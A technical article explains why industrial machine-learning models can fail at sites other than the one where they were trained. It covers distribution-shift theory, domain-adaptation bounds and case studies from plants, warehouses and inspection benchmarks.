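# Site-specific training of industrial AI and the risk of using models outside the conditions they were trained for

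## Industrial machine learning and how it reaches a site

Industrial machine learning uses models that learn from data, instead of following hand-written rules, to do work in factories, warehouses and process plants. Such a model may check products for defects, estimate machine wear, set valves or move a robot arm. A firm often develops a model in one place and runs it in another. The model's site is the plant, warehouse or production line where it runs, which has its own equipment, layout, products and working practices. Site-specific training uses data from that site, either to train a model from scratch or to fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset.

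A model can perform well where its developer built it but badly at the site, and its output may not show the difference.

### Four kinds of industrial model

In visual inspection, a camera photographs each product and a model labels the picture good or defective. Earlier systems were based on rules. An expert described the ideal product, software measured departures from it, and each new product or type of defect required more programming. *Trimming the Risk* (Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2024) describes a learned system that checks the printing on wooden popsicle sticks. Its developers collected 700 images of good prints and 512 of defective ones, then trained a neural network (a model with many layers of adjustable numbers) to tell them apart, so they did not have to specify how pale a logo may be before it counts as a defect.

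Other models predict the state of a machine from sensor readings such as vibration or temperature. Rolling bearings, which let a shaft turn with little friction, are a much-studied case. Damage to one of a bearing's rings changes the machine's vibration, and a model trained on enough recordings of healthy and damaged bearings can identify the fault before the bearing fails. *Addressing Concept Drift in Machine Learning-Based Monitoring of Manufacturing Processes* (Jourdan, 2024) applied the same idea at a pigment producer to monitor a sieving machine's mesh, which can tear.

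In process control, the model acts on the plant itself. At Yokkaichi in Japan, the synthetic-rubber maker ENEOS Materials runs a distillation column that purifies butadiene. Control-room staff used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, which conventional automatic control had not managed to do. The automation supplier Yokogawa trained a model for this task by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher numerical reward. The model ran the valves continuously for 35 days in early 2022. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that by 2026 the model had been in service for more than four years, and that the column used about 40% less steam than under manual control. Yokogawa sponsored the article, which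 is based on an ENEOS manager's talk at Yokogawa's own conference. Yokogawa (2025) has also announced several coordinated control models at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

Learned robot control is the newest of these uses. A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Siemens adapted one at its factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot had to take a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable from a pile of similar bags and tuck it into the free space in a box that already held the product. The team fine-tuned π0.5, an existing VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence, on 2,535 recorded episodes (about ten hours) of people controlling the robot's two arms remotely. The final success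 rates "did not meet expectations".

### Training and held-out testing

Most inspection and monitoring models learn from labelled examples. Each example pairs an input x, say an image, with the right answer y, say "defective". The model is a function f with adjustable parameters θ, and a loss L puts a number on how wrong an answer is. Training searches for the parameters that make the average loss over the N examples as small as possible:

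(1/N) · Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A robot model like the one at Erlangen learns in much the same way, with a person's recorded movement as the right answer. The Yokkaichi controller learned without such answers, on a simulator that engineers had built from plant data, so its training covered only conditions the simulator could produce.

A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a model works well, because a large enough model can memorise them. Developers therefore divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model's parameters and the validation set to choose settings that training does not adjust, such as the model's size. They use the test set only once, at the end, and judge the model by its score on that set.

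That score estimates the expected loss over the population of cases from which the data came, which statisticians write as a distribution P. The estimate is sound if the test examples are independent draws from P. A different camera in a different building produces images from another distribution, Q, which the test does not cover. Testing on another thousand images from the old camera would make the estimate for P more precise but leave the score on Q as uncertain as before.

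Research on bearings shows that even a small step from P to Q can matter. The public datasets hold many recordings of each bearing, and if recordings of one bearing are in both the training set and the test set, a model can score well by recognising the bearing instead of the fault. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, cite earlier studies in which accuracy fell from near 100% to around 40–60% once the test set contained only bearings the model had not been trained on. Part of such a drop could come from having fewer bearings to train on. To rule that out, Vieira and colleagues kept each trained model fixed and changed only the test set. In one simulation with artificial bearings, where the best possible diagnosis is right 90.3% of the time, a simple classifier scored higher than that on bearings from its own training set,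 which it could not have done using fault signs alone.

The flawed method is still common. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 and found that 17 had split their data at random or by operating condition, such as load, which lets the same bearing appear in both the training and test data. The remaining paper did not describe its split. Sixteen of the 18 reported scores of 98% or better. Vieira and colleagues' own experiments stay within single test rigs, so they do not directly measure what happens at a new site. But a new plant is a far bigger change than a new bearing on the same rig, so a score that does not carry over to a new bearing is a poor guide to performance at a new plant.

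The popsicle-stick model had to reach an F1 score of at least 90% on held-out images before its developers tested it at a plant. (F1 combines the share of items flagged as a class that belong to it and the share of items in that class that the model finds.) The model scored 93.2% in development and 45.7% on images from the on-site test. A similar model for glass bottles fell from 93.3% to 76.6%. Abbassi and colleagues took the production images from periods when the models were performing badly, so these figures show how far a score can fall but don't measure the usual drop.

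### What differs between sites

*Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, lists five steps for putting a vision model into a warehouse: mount the cameras, collect images, label them, train the model and deploy it. Firms often repeat all five in each building, even when the model looks for the same thing everywhere. The Amazon team wanted to spot faulty forks on the lifts that carry goods between floors. In the laboratory, a camera on a floor tripod captured one fork at a time. At one warehouse, the lowest fork of a lift stopped about a metre above the floor, so the team had to mount the camera elsewhere, where it captured two forks in each frame. At another, existing wiring prevented the team from placing a camera at floor level. The backgrounds in the only available view varied so much that the team estimated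 it would need more than 100,000 training images to cover them.

Lighting is easier to control. The Siemens team added light panels to the robot cell and fixtures to hold the box and the bin in place. These reduce variation, but they also become part of the training conditions, so the training data contains no examples of the task without them.

Jourdan describes a training set as a snapshot of a manufacturing process, after which tools wear down, sensors age and someone moves a machine. Change that builds up at one site in this way is called drift, and *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, lists it among the risks to essential services. Materials and temperatures also vary. The Yokkaichi column has to operate through daily changes in feedstock and a swing of about 40°C in outside temperature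 over the year. In *What robot makers learn from the people using their machines* (The Infinite Loop by Nebius), the robot maker Chef Robotics says that slight changes in temperature in food plants alter how an ingredient behaves under a robot's scoop.

Some differences between sites do not appear in images. The arms at Erlangen require 500 commands a second, and the team had to write software to fill in the steps between the operator's slower commands. An arm with a different control rate would need that work redone. Customer specifications can also change the right answer for the same image. In the glass-bottle system, an upright bottle is correct under one packing plan and a defect under another, and more photographs of bottles will not show which plan applies. At Siemens, the bag must lie low enough for the box to close flat, a rule that comes from the next step on the line.

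Statisticians classify such differences by whether the inputs, the frequency of each outcome or the correct answer for a given input has changed. Who knows about a difference often matters more to the people installing a system than which kind it is.

### From the supplier to production

Three parties usually share that knowledge. The developer trains the model and knows what is in the training data. The integrator assembles the machine or AI system from bought parts, installs it and decides where the cameras go. The operator runs the site and knows its products, shifts and unusual days. One firm may hold several of these roles. Siemens held all of them at Erlangen, apart from the original training of π0.5. At Yokkaichi, Yokogawa supplied the model, and ENEOS supplied the plant, the process data and the judgement of its staff. ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for industrial robot cells (ISO,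 2025), sets requirements from design through commissioning to disposal, and covers only misuse that the integrator could reasonably foresee.

The usual sequence of tests for a new industrial system predates machine learning. The buyer first tests the system at the supplier's premises, in a factory acceptance test. After the supplier ships and installs it, the buyer tests it again in place, in a site acceptance test. A site integration test then checks that it works with the equipment around it. IEC's *Automation systems in the process industry* (2024) gives requirements and checklists for these tests, so that owner, buyer and vendor can agree in advance on who does what. BSI's *Automation systems in the process industry* shows that the standard excludes commissioning, which it treats as separate work, and the validation of safety systems. Engineers also use "commissioning" more broadly,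 for all the installing, adjusting and testing at a site before production begins. This broader sense is more useful for learned systems, because adjusting and testing them overlap.

This sequence does not fully test a learned model. A factory acceptance test uses the supplier's lighting and samples, so a pass, like a good held-out score, does not show how the model will perform under the site's own conditions. Both projects above therefore added stages. At Yokkaichi, engineers reviewed the model's behaviour on the simulator, and then for six months staff checked each setting it recommended and entered the acceptable ones into the control system by hand. After that, the model controlled the valves directly, within fixed limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks active. Siemens first recorded around 900 episodes in a mock cell in a research laboratory, and then had about two weeks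 on the factory floor. There the team made the task harder in rounds, requiring at least 70% success before moving on to the next.

### Why a failing model can go unnoticed

A conventional industrial robot repeats movements that an engineer has programmed. It typically does one task and needs a lot of engineering to take on another. The start-up Skild AI hopes to remove this limitation with a general robot model for Foxconn's assembly lines in Houston, according to The Indian Express' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines*. But the rigidity is also useful, because it usually makes faults obvious to anyone standing nearby. If a part sits two centimetres out of place, the gripper misses it or hits something, a sensor trips and the line stops. There are exceptions, such as a scripted robot that lays glue in the wrong place for hours.

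A learned model returns an answer for any input of the right format, including one unlike anything in its training data. Many models attach a confidence score to each answer, and an obvious safeguard is to set aside answers with low scores. Abbassi and colleagues tried this to keep doubtful images out of later retraining. On held-out data, 3.3% of the stick images and 3.8% of the bottle images got wrong answers that passed the filter. In the bad periods on site, the shares were 16.6% and 30.5%. For the bottles, the filter stopped only about one wrong answer in fifteen.

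Staff may have no other way to tell whether the model's output is correct. Jourdan points out that a factory seldom has a continuous supply of correct labels to compare with the output, and would have little need for the model if it did. Robot failures can also go unnoticed at first. In the final Siemens trials without simplifying constraints, about two-thirds of the failed attempts left some of the bag's contents on top of the product, which staff may not notice until someone tries to close the box.

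### The argument in four premises

The case for training on site data and then testing at the site depends on four premises, any one of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. A model's performance is known only near its training conditions. This is weaker than the claim that models fail everywhere else, and some do hold up. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the Yokkaichi model ran stably through winter and summer, and that the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant during a shutdown. Yet in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the company describes a new version, refined with data from ENEOS, that started up in April 2022 after the shutdown. Both accounts can be true if the old model would have coped and Yokogawa replaced it anyway. But then the year of stable running belongs mostly to the refined model, and it is weak evidence that a model can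 ride out changes to its plant untouched.

2. Sites differ in ways that matter. Plenty of differences are harmless, and only measurement shows which are not. Firms can also remove a difference instead of training for it, as Siemens did with its light panels.

3. Data from the site closes most of the gap. Ten hours of demonstrations from the factory floor did not bring the Siemens robot up to the level its developers wanted, so "most" has to be shown case by case. Liu and colleagues press from the other side: they trained only on laboratory images and tried to make the warehouse images resemble them, which, if it works, spares the site the labelling and retraining.

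4. Tests and checks catch most of what remains. A test covers only the conditions that someone thought to include, and the confidence filter on the bottle line shows how badly a plausible check can do. ENEOS did not stake its plant on this premise. Yoshiro Sakura, the manager who presented the project, said that the model "was never the only safety barrier", and staff could switch it off and return to conventional control at any time.

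## What distribution shift is

The first premise depends on how near a site is to a model's training conditions, and statisticians make "near" precise by comparing probability distributions. Each case consists of an input x and its right answer y. A joint distribution gives the probability of each such pair, for example of a dark photograph together with the answer "defective". Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of the training data, P(x, y), and that of the data at the site, Q(x, y). *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, uses the same definition under the name "dataset shift". The definition includes harmless differences, such as a new floor colour at the edge of every photograph that doesn't change the model's answers.

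### Covariate, label and concept shift

There are two ways to split the joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is the probability of each answer given the input. P(y) is how often each answer is correct, and P(x | y) describes what the inputs with a given answer look like, for example photographs of defective bottles.

In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs (or "covariates"), P(x), changes, but P(y | x) does not. If the lighting in a bottling plant gets dimmer, photographs of the bottles get darker, but the same bottles still count as cracked. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Its list of causes also includes sensor mountings that degrade and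 vibrate, and a software module that uses Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit.

In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. For example, a plant with newer moulding machines produces fewer cracked bottles, but the cracks look the same as those at other plants.

In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input has a different right answer. For example, two customers may disagree about whether the same scratch is a defect. Much of the literature calls this "concept drift", even when there is no gradual change over time.

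The kind of shift to expect depends partly on whether a model predicts effects from causes or causes from effects. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) repeats an earlier observation that covariate shift suits models that predict effects from causes, and label shift suits models that predict causes from effects. An inspection model detects a crack from a picture that the crack caused, so label shift is a natural first guess. A model that predicts product quality from machine settings predicts an effect from its causes, which suits covariate shift. Operators may choose new settings, but the settings still affect the product in the same way.

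Real differences between sites can change more than one distribution at once. If the hall is so dark that cracks don't show, the same near-black picture can come from a good bottle or a cracked one, so P(y | x) changes along with P(x). In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Amos Storkey treats changes of camera and lighting as a separate category, "domain shift", in which the measuring system turns the same object into different numbers. Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, instead uses "domain shift" for a change in both P(x) and P(y | x), and warns that the literature is inconsistent. Label shift also changes P(y | x) for ambiguous inputs, since a faint line is more likely to be a crack where cracks are common. The term "concept shift" is therefore clearest when kept for cases where the rule itself has changed. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026)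 reports criticism that neither covariate shift nor label shift alone is enough for common adaptation tasks, and studies shifts that combine them.

### A lower defect rate with the same model

Suppose an inspection model catches 95% of defective parts and falsely rejects 1% of good ones. At a plant where 2% of parts are defective, 10,000 parts include 200 defective ones. The model flags 190 of those and 98 of the 9,800 good parts, so 190 of its 288 alarms are real, or 66%. At a plant with a 0.2% defect rate, the same number of parts includes only 20 defective ones. The model flags 19 of them and about 100 good parts, so only 16% of its alarms are real. For a defect rate π, the share of real alarms is

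0.95π / (0.95π + 0.01(1 − π))

| Defect rate | Alarms per 10,000 parts | Share of alarms that are real | Missed defects per 10,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 119 | 16% | 1 |
| 2% | 288 | 66% | 10 |
| 10% | 1,040 | 91% | 50 |

Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift a fixed model keeps its detection rate and its false-reject rate, because both depend only on what good and defective parts look like. Overall accuracy also barely changes, from 98.9% at the plant with a 2% defect rate to 99.0% at the plant with a 0.2% rate. But staff at the second plant have to re-examine about five good parts for every real defect, and they may stop taking alarms seriously. At a plant with a 10% defect rate, the alarms are very reliable, but 50 defective parts get through in every 10,000 inspected.

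A plant can use the same theorem to estimate its defect rate from the share of parts the model flags, without labelling anything. In this example the estimate is (alarm rate − 0.01) / 0.94, so an alarm rate of 1.19% gives a defect rate of 0.2%, which is correct. The method fails if the shift is of another kind. Suppose dust on the lens raises false rejects from 1% to 3% while the defect rate stays at 0.2%. The alarm rate rises to about 3.2%, and the formula gives a defect rate of 2.3%, more than ten times too high. A type of defect that was absent from the training data also breaks the assumption, because defective parts no longer look the way they did in training. Lipton and colleagues state that the task is impossible without an assumption about how the distribution changed.

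### The same scratch for two customers

Suppose a supplier makes the same housing for two customers. Three per cent of the housings have a light scratch, which customer A accepts and customer B does not. A model trained to A's standard correctly passes the scratched housings for A. When the supplier uses it on B's order, the photographs have the same distribution as before, and the model raises the same share of alarms with the same confidence scores. But 300 of every 10,000 housings are now missed defects. The supplier could not detect this change by comparing old images with new ones, however many it used, and would need labels made to B's standard.

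*A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (Bauer, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case. The team photographed 46 components from two used car gearboxes and labelled the images as acceptable or not, allowing light scratches but not larger ones. Their model learned to associate certain surface irregularities with defects. It then flagged similar irregularities on a slightly worn cast component, although the team judged them still acceptable.

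The team's standard was not perfectly stable either. When its members rechecked 635 images on which a model had low confidence, they changed 106 of their own labels. If one small group revises a sixth of its borderline judgements, inspectors at two plants will probably disagree, even under the same written rule.

Whether a difference counts as concept shift depends on what the developer treats as the input. If the input is the photograph plus the customer's name, the right answer for each input stays fixed, and a change of customer is only a covariate shift. Adding the name helps once the training data includes labels for both customers. It doesn't help with B's first order unless someone has turned B's specification into a rule that the system can apply.

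### Problems that resemble distribution shift

A rare event is not a shift if it is equally rare in training and in use. Suppose one part in 10,000 has a particular casting flaw, both where the training data were collected and at the plant. A training set of 1,000 random parts has a 90% chance of containing no example of the flaw, so the model may well miss it even though P and Q are identical. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car developed for Europe. A Chinese road sign is outside the car's intended conditions, while a rare European sign is within them, but the training images may contain too few examples for the model to learn it. More data from the original source can fix a shortage of rare examples, especially if someone looks for them, but a small batch of ordinary images from a new site probably won't.

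A model overfits when it learns accidental details of its training examples. Overfitting lowers the score on any new data, including data from the original source, so a properly separated held-out test detects it. A model that scores 97% on its training set and 70% on held-out data has overfitted. If it scores 97% on the training set, 96% on held-out data and 70% at the site, the likely cause of the drop is distribution shift. When the split is flawed, as in the bearing studies, the held-out test misses the overfitting. The score then drops only when the model is used at a plant, and the drop looks like the result of a difference between sites.

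A broken sensor shifts the distribution, and Hodge and colleagues list blurred camera images among the causes of covariate shift. The remedy is to repair the sensor, because retraining on the faulty readings would fit the model to the fault, and the model could fail again once the sensor was fixed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* that software faults, bad data and natural change can all produce the same alert, so the alert alone doesn't identify the cause. Some shifts are what a monitoring model is meant to find, and a system that discarded all unfamiliar readings would lose the evidence of a fault. *FactoryBench* (2026), for example, compares a robot arm's sensor readings in healthy runs and in runs with a deliberate disturbance, and finds a clear shift, larger on some joints than on others.

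In a deliberate attack, someone chooses the inputs to make the model fail, often by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A change such as dimmer lighting in a hall isn't designed to cause failure, so good results under new lighting are weak evidence that the model can resist an attack. Attacks can also be harder to detect. In experiments in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), deliberately crafted changes were the hardest to detect when they affected only a small fraction of the images.

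### Shift between sites and drift at one site

A developer can measure the difference between two running plants before moving a model from one to the other. Drift is harder to prepare for because nobody can collect next year's data today. However, staff facing drift have already seen the model work at their site and have old records from the same machines to compare with new ones, a history that a new site lacks.

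In *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) show drift in chip-making data. Their models estimate a quality measurement for each silicon wafer from sensor readings, because measuring every wafer is slow and expensive. Over time, the readings from representative sensors rose gradually, which is covariate shift. The measured quality values also rose from month to month, which the team classes as label shift. Ageing equipment causes gradual changes like these, while maintenance and process adjustments can cause sudden ones. After a major overhaul, a line's data may differ from the model's training data as much as another plant's would. The team's method keeps correcting itself with the true measurements of earlier wafers, but few factories have a supply of such labels.

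A distribution can also shift when no plant has changed. In Storkey's example, a retailer gets a product from several factories in proportions that vary with its supply chain. A model that inspects goods at the retailer's warehouse would receive a different mix each time the retailer switched suppliers. Robots can also cause shift themselves, because their movements affect what their cameras record next and small errors can build up.

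### What theory can guarantee at a new site

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how large a model's error can be on a distribution other than the one it learned from. For a choice between two answers, such as good and defective, they prove that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the trained model, S is the source (the training distribution) and T is the target (the site). The last two terms also depend on H, the family of models the developer could have ended up with, such as every possible setting of one neural network.

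- ε_S(h) is the source error, the share of wrong answers on the training distribution. An ordinary held-out test estimates it.
- d(S, T) is the divergence, which measures how different the inputs are in ways that matter to this family of models. Take any two models in H and find how often they disagree on source inputs and on target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. Estimating it takes images from both places but no labels. A practical approximation is to train a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart: the worse the best classifier does, the smaller the divergence.
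- λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single model in H can achieve. If λ is large, no model in the family suits both places.

The proof compares h with the best joint model, h*. At the site, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½ · d(S, T) more often at the site than at the source, and at the source they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates to ½ · d(S, T) gives the bound.

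In the example of the two customers, suppose the model makes no mistakes by A's standard, so the source error is zero. The photographs have the same distribution, so the divergence is also zero. Any model must be wrong about the scratched housings for one customer or the other, so λ is 3%. The bound therefore limits the error on B's order to 3%, which is also the actual error. But the supplier can't know that λ is 3% without B's labels.

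The bound therefore cannot certify a site. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that bounds of this type always seem to contain a term that nobody can estimate, which reflects how hard the adaptation problem itself is. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) replaces λ with the distance between the two sites' labelling rules. This distance is easier to interpret, but it still requires knowing the rule at the new site.

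The divergence is hard to estimate precisely, even though estimating it needs no labels. The full theorem adds an allowance for estimating it from a limited sample. For a very simple family of models, with a VC dimension (a standard measure of flexibility) of 10, and 10,000 images from each place, the allowance alone is about 57 percentage points at 95% confidence. Neural networks are usually far more flexible. The bound describes well what can go wrong at a site, but the number it produces will often be too large to be useful.

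A better training method doesn't solve this. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) considers any method that has labelled source data and unlabelled target data. It examines three assumptions: that the right answer for each input is the same in the source and the target (covariate shift), that the divergence between their inputs is small, and that λ, the lowest combined error a single model in the class can achieve on both, is small. Small divergence and small λ are together enough for learning to succeed. If only one of them is assumed, then even under covariate shift, every method has a case in which, at least half the time, it produces a model that is wrong on at least half of the target inputs.

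In a version of their construction, the laboratory's gauge gives only odd readings in microns and the site's gauge gives only even ones, over the same range. Every part in the laboratory is good. No reading occurs in both places, so none has two different answers, and the covariate-shift assumption holds. For simple models that apply a single cut-off, the divergence is tiny. But the data fit a site where every part is good just as well as a site where every part is defective. Any model the developer trains will have error rates in those two situations that add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The example is artificial, but photographs have a similar problem. Two plants almost never produce exactly the same picture, so assuming that identical pictures have the same answer helps little without also assuming that similar pictures have similar answers.

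Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also test a popular remedy, which gives more weight to the training examples that most resemble the site's data. They construct two cases with the same labelled training data and the same unlabelled site data. Reweighting cuts the error at the site from 100% to almost nothing in one case and raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other. Without labels from the site, a developer cannot tell which case applies.

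These are worst cases, and they don't show that models usually fail at new sites. Unlabelled site data can still help. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* describes settings where it provably does and where most of the data can be unlabelled, although the total amount of data needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

A developer with a random labelled sample from the site can estimate ε_T directly from the model's error on that sample. Labelled site data also helps in training. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues show that if the developer gives the site data a weight α and the source data a weight of 1 − α, the weighted error differs from the true site error by at most (1 − α)(½ · d(S, T) + λ). Increasing α reduces the effect of the difference between sites, but if site data is scarce, it also makes the model depend heavily on a few examples.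 This is the theoretical case for the third premise, but it does not specify how many labels a plant needs.

### When a model can extrapolate safely

Storkey argues that covariate shift does no harm to a model that has learned the true relationship between input and answer, since that relationship holds for any input. The first premise is therefore too pessimistic for such a model. A model with the wrong form, however, may fit the training data well and other data badly.

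Pressure loss in a pipe is a simple example. In fast, turbulent flow through a rough pipe, the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the flow. In units where the loss equals the square of the flow, it rises from 1 to 4 as the flow rises from 1 to 2. A straight line trained on this range fits it to within 0.17, but at a flow of 4 the line predicts a loss of 9.8, and the true value is 16. A model of the form k × flow², with only k fitted to the same data, predicts 16. A flexible neural network could fit the training range better than the line and still predict almost any value at a flow of 4, because the training data don't constrain its predictions there.

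Physics can justify extrapolation, but only where the law applies. In slow, smooth flow, the pressure loss is proportional to the flow, and the squared formula is wrong. The constant k also differs between pipes, so a new site has its own k, and deposits inside the pipe change it over the years. A few measurements can determine k, so a correct law can greatly reduce the site data needed, but some is still required.

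Knowledge of the measuring equipment can help in a similar way. Storkey describes how to match two cameras that render brightness differently, by estimating one correction from the spread of pixel values in their pictures. This works if the scenes are alike and brightness is the only difference. The supplier cannot learn from such a correction, or from any physical law, whether customer B accepts scratches.

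The process-control case at Yokkaichi looks like the best candidate for safe extrapolation, because the same heat and mass balances govern a distillation column in every season. But if the controller's training simulator already covered winter and summer temperatures, a year of stable operation shows only that the controller worked within its training conditions. To test extrapolation, engineers would have to run the column under a condition they had left out of the simulator, with staff ready to take manual control of the valves.

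## How inspection and monitoring models fare at a new site

Testing a distillation controller outside its training conditions puts a plant at risk. Inspection and monitoring models are easier to test because they only observe. An engineer can run one on a new site's pictures or sensor readings and compare its answers with the correct ones while production continues. These comparisons are the most direct evidence on the second premise, that sites differ in ways that matter.

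### Three detectors at an Amazon warehouse

A lift fork whose tines have moved out of line can crash into other parts of the lift. Liu and colleagues built a two-step system to spot such forks. A trained detector first finds the fork's "front rectangles" and "front sticks" in each picture. A fixed rule then measures the tines' spacing and vertical alignment and flags the fork if they are outside set limits.

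Only the detector learns from data, and the team trained three detectors on 5,866 laboratory images. Mask R-CNN and RTMDet are convolutional networks, which analyse a picture through small local filters. Grounding DINO uses a transformer, which compares patches of the picture. The three performed almost equally well on 1,467 held-out laboratory images, so the team expected them to be about equally good at spotting faulty forks. At the warehouse, their accuracies differed by up to 90 percentage points.

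| Detector | Laboratory: finding the parts (mAP) | Warehouse: judging the forks (accuracy) | False alarms in 1,089 warehouse images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 94.9% | 63.4% | 399 |
| RTMDet | 95.3% | 3.2% | 1,054 |
| Grounding DINO | 96.1% | 93.4% | 72 |

The two percentages measure different things, so one can't meaningfully be subtracted from the other. The laboratory score, mean average precision (mAP), combines how many of the parts the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. The warehouse score is the share of images that the detector and the rule together classified correctly. The team doesn't report mAP for the warehouse. RTMDet may have stopped detecting the parts there, or may have located them with small errors that broke the spacing rule almost every time.

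Comparing the detectors is still informative because all three were tested on the same warehouse images. They had scored within 1.2 points of each other on a held-out test, with no sign that one would flag nearly every fork in the warehouse.

Grounding DINO's transformer, which Liu and colleagues point to as the key difference, can't be the whole explanation, because the two convolutional detectors are 60 points apart, twice the gap between Mask R-CNN and Grounding DINO. Three detectors and one warehouse are too few to show which property made the difference.

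### Matching the view, and a building that prevented it

The team got these results after working hard to make the warehouse pictures resemble the laboratory ones. They compared several camera views and chose a front view, which shows every tine and has the lift wall as its background in both buildings. They trained on forks seen from various angles, but in use they wanted every picture to look the same. So they marked out a region of the camera's view, used software to detect changes there between frames, and took a picture when a fork passed through. This method puts the fork in nearly the same position each time and discards empty frames.

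One lift at the warehouse stopped too high for the floor tripod, and maintenance crews might need to remove shuttles above a camera on the floor, so the team mounted the camera near the existing security cameras. They also moved the trigger region to where the forks looked most like the training images and wrote extra code for frames with two forks. They did not run the detectors without these measures, so their results don't show how much matching the training images helped.

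At the other warehouse, wiring prevented the team from placing a camera at floor level, so they could not match the view at all. They tried fisheye cameras fixed to the wiring, but parts at the far edges of the fork stayed hidden even after software had straightened the picture. At the top of the lift, other equipment blocked the front view of the fork. The study gives no accuracy figure for this building. More training images may help a detector cope with a cluttered background, but they can't help it detect parts that are hidden from the camera.

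### A test without faulty forks

In every row of the warehouse results, accuracy and the false-positive rate add up to 100%. Suppose a share p of the images shows faulty forks. Write FPR for the share of sound forks that the system flags, and FNR for the share of faulty forks that it misses. Then

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) · FPR − p · FNR

accuracy + FPR = 1 + p · (FPR − FNR)

The sum is 1 only if p is zero or the false-positive rate equals the miss rate. Three detectors with false-positive rates of 37%, 97% and 7% are unlikely to each have a matching miss rate by chance. The team also treats every alarm as a mistake in its later calculations, so the warehouse images almost certainly contained no faulty fork.

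Grounding DINO's 93.4% is therefore the share of pictures of sound forks that it correctly passed. A program that passed every picture would have scored 100%. Nobody knows how many faulty forks the detector would miss at this warehouse, and measuring that would require testing it on enough faulty forks, real or staged. The 1,089 pictures also show only 20 forks in a single lift, about 54 pictures of each, so the sample is smaller than it looks.

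Once the system can tell forks apart, Liu and colleagues expect to remove the remaining false alarms by declaring a fork faulty only after two or more alarms. An average fork had about 4 alarms in 54 pictures, so they estimate the chance of a repeat at 7.4% and forecast that the false-positive rate would fall "from 6.61% to 0%".

This calculation treats the errors as independent, and even then the answer isn't zero. Two pictures of a sound fork would both be wrong 0.44% of the time. The system takes many more than two pictures, so a sound fork has many chances to collect a second alarm. With independent errors, the probability of at least two alarms in 54 pictures is

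1 − 0.9339⁵⁴ − 54 · 0.0661 · 0.9339⁵³ ≈ 0.88

At that rate the rule would flag about 18 of the 20 sound forks. If the two alarms had to come from consecutive pictures, it would still flag about four.

The errors are probably not independent, since the same fork passes the same camera in front of the same wall. In the extreme case, nearly all 72 false alarms would have come from one fork and part of a second, perhaps because of a stain or a shadow. A second look would then repeat the mistake, but only for those two forks, and a maintenance crew could inspect them once and make a note. This would be much easier to handle than alarms spread over the whole lift. The team could not identify individual forks, so they don't know whether the false alarms were concentrated or spread out.

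### The same products under different light

The camera position, the lift and the background all changed at once at the warehouse, whereas a benchmark can change one condition at a time. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 8,000 photographs covering eight inspection tasks, some with transparent or overlapping objects. Because a factory can rarely collect every kind of defect in advance, the detectors train only on pictures of good products and mark anything that differs from them.

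One of the hidden test sets uses the same lighting as the training images. For another, MVTec, the machine-vision company that publishes the dataset, photographed the same scenes, with the same products and defects, under varied lighting. Any drop in scores between the two sets therefore comes from the lighting. The varied set also includes some images under the regular lighting, so the drop under unfamiliar lighting alone is probably larger than the measured drop.

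*From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a competition on this dataset. Detectors were scored by pixel-level F1, which is high when the area a detector marks closely matches the real defect. MSFlow, an older detector, fell from 21.8% under regular light to 9.0% under varied light, and EfficientAD fell from 15.4% to 8.0%. The winning entry fell only from 53.8% to 51.4%, while its rivals lost between 9% and 12% of their scores. The organisers credit much of the improvement to larger pre-trained networks and to artificial variations of the training images, including changes to their lighting.

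A detector with a small relative loss can still perform poorly. PatchCore, another older detector, lost 8% of its score, but it scored only 3.7% to begin with.

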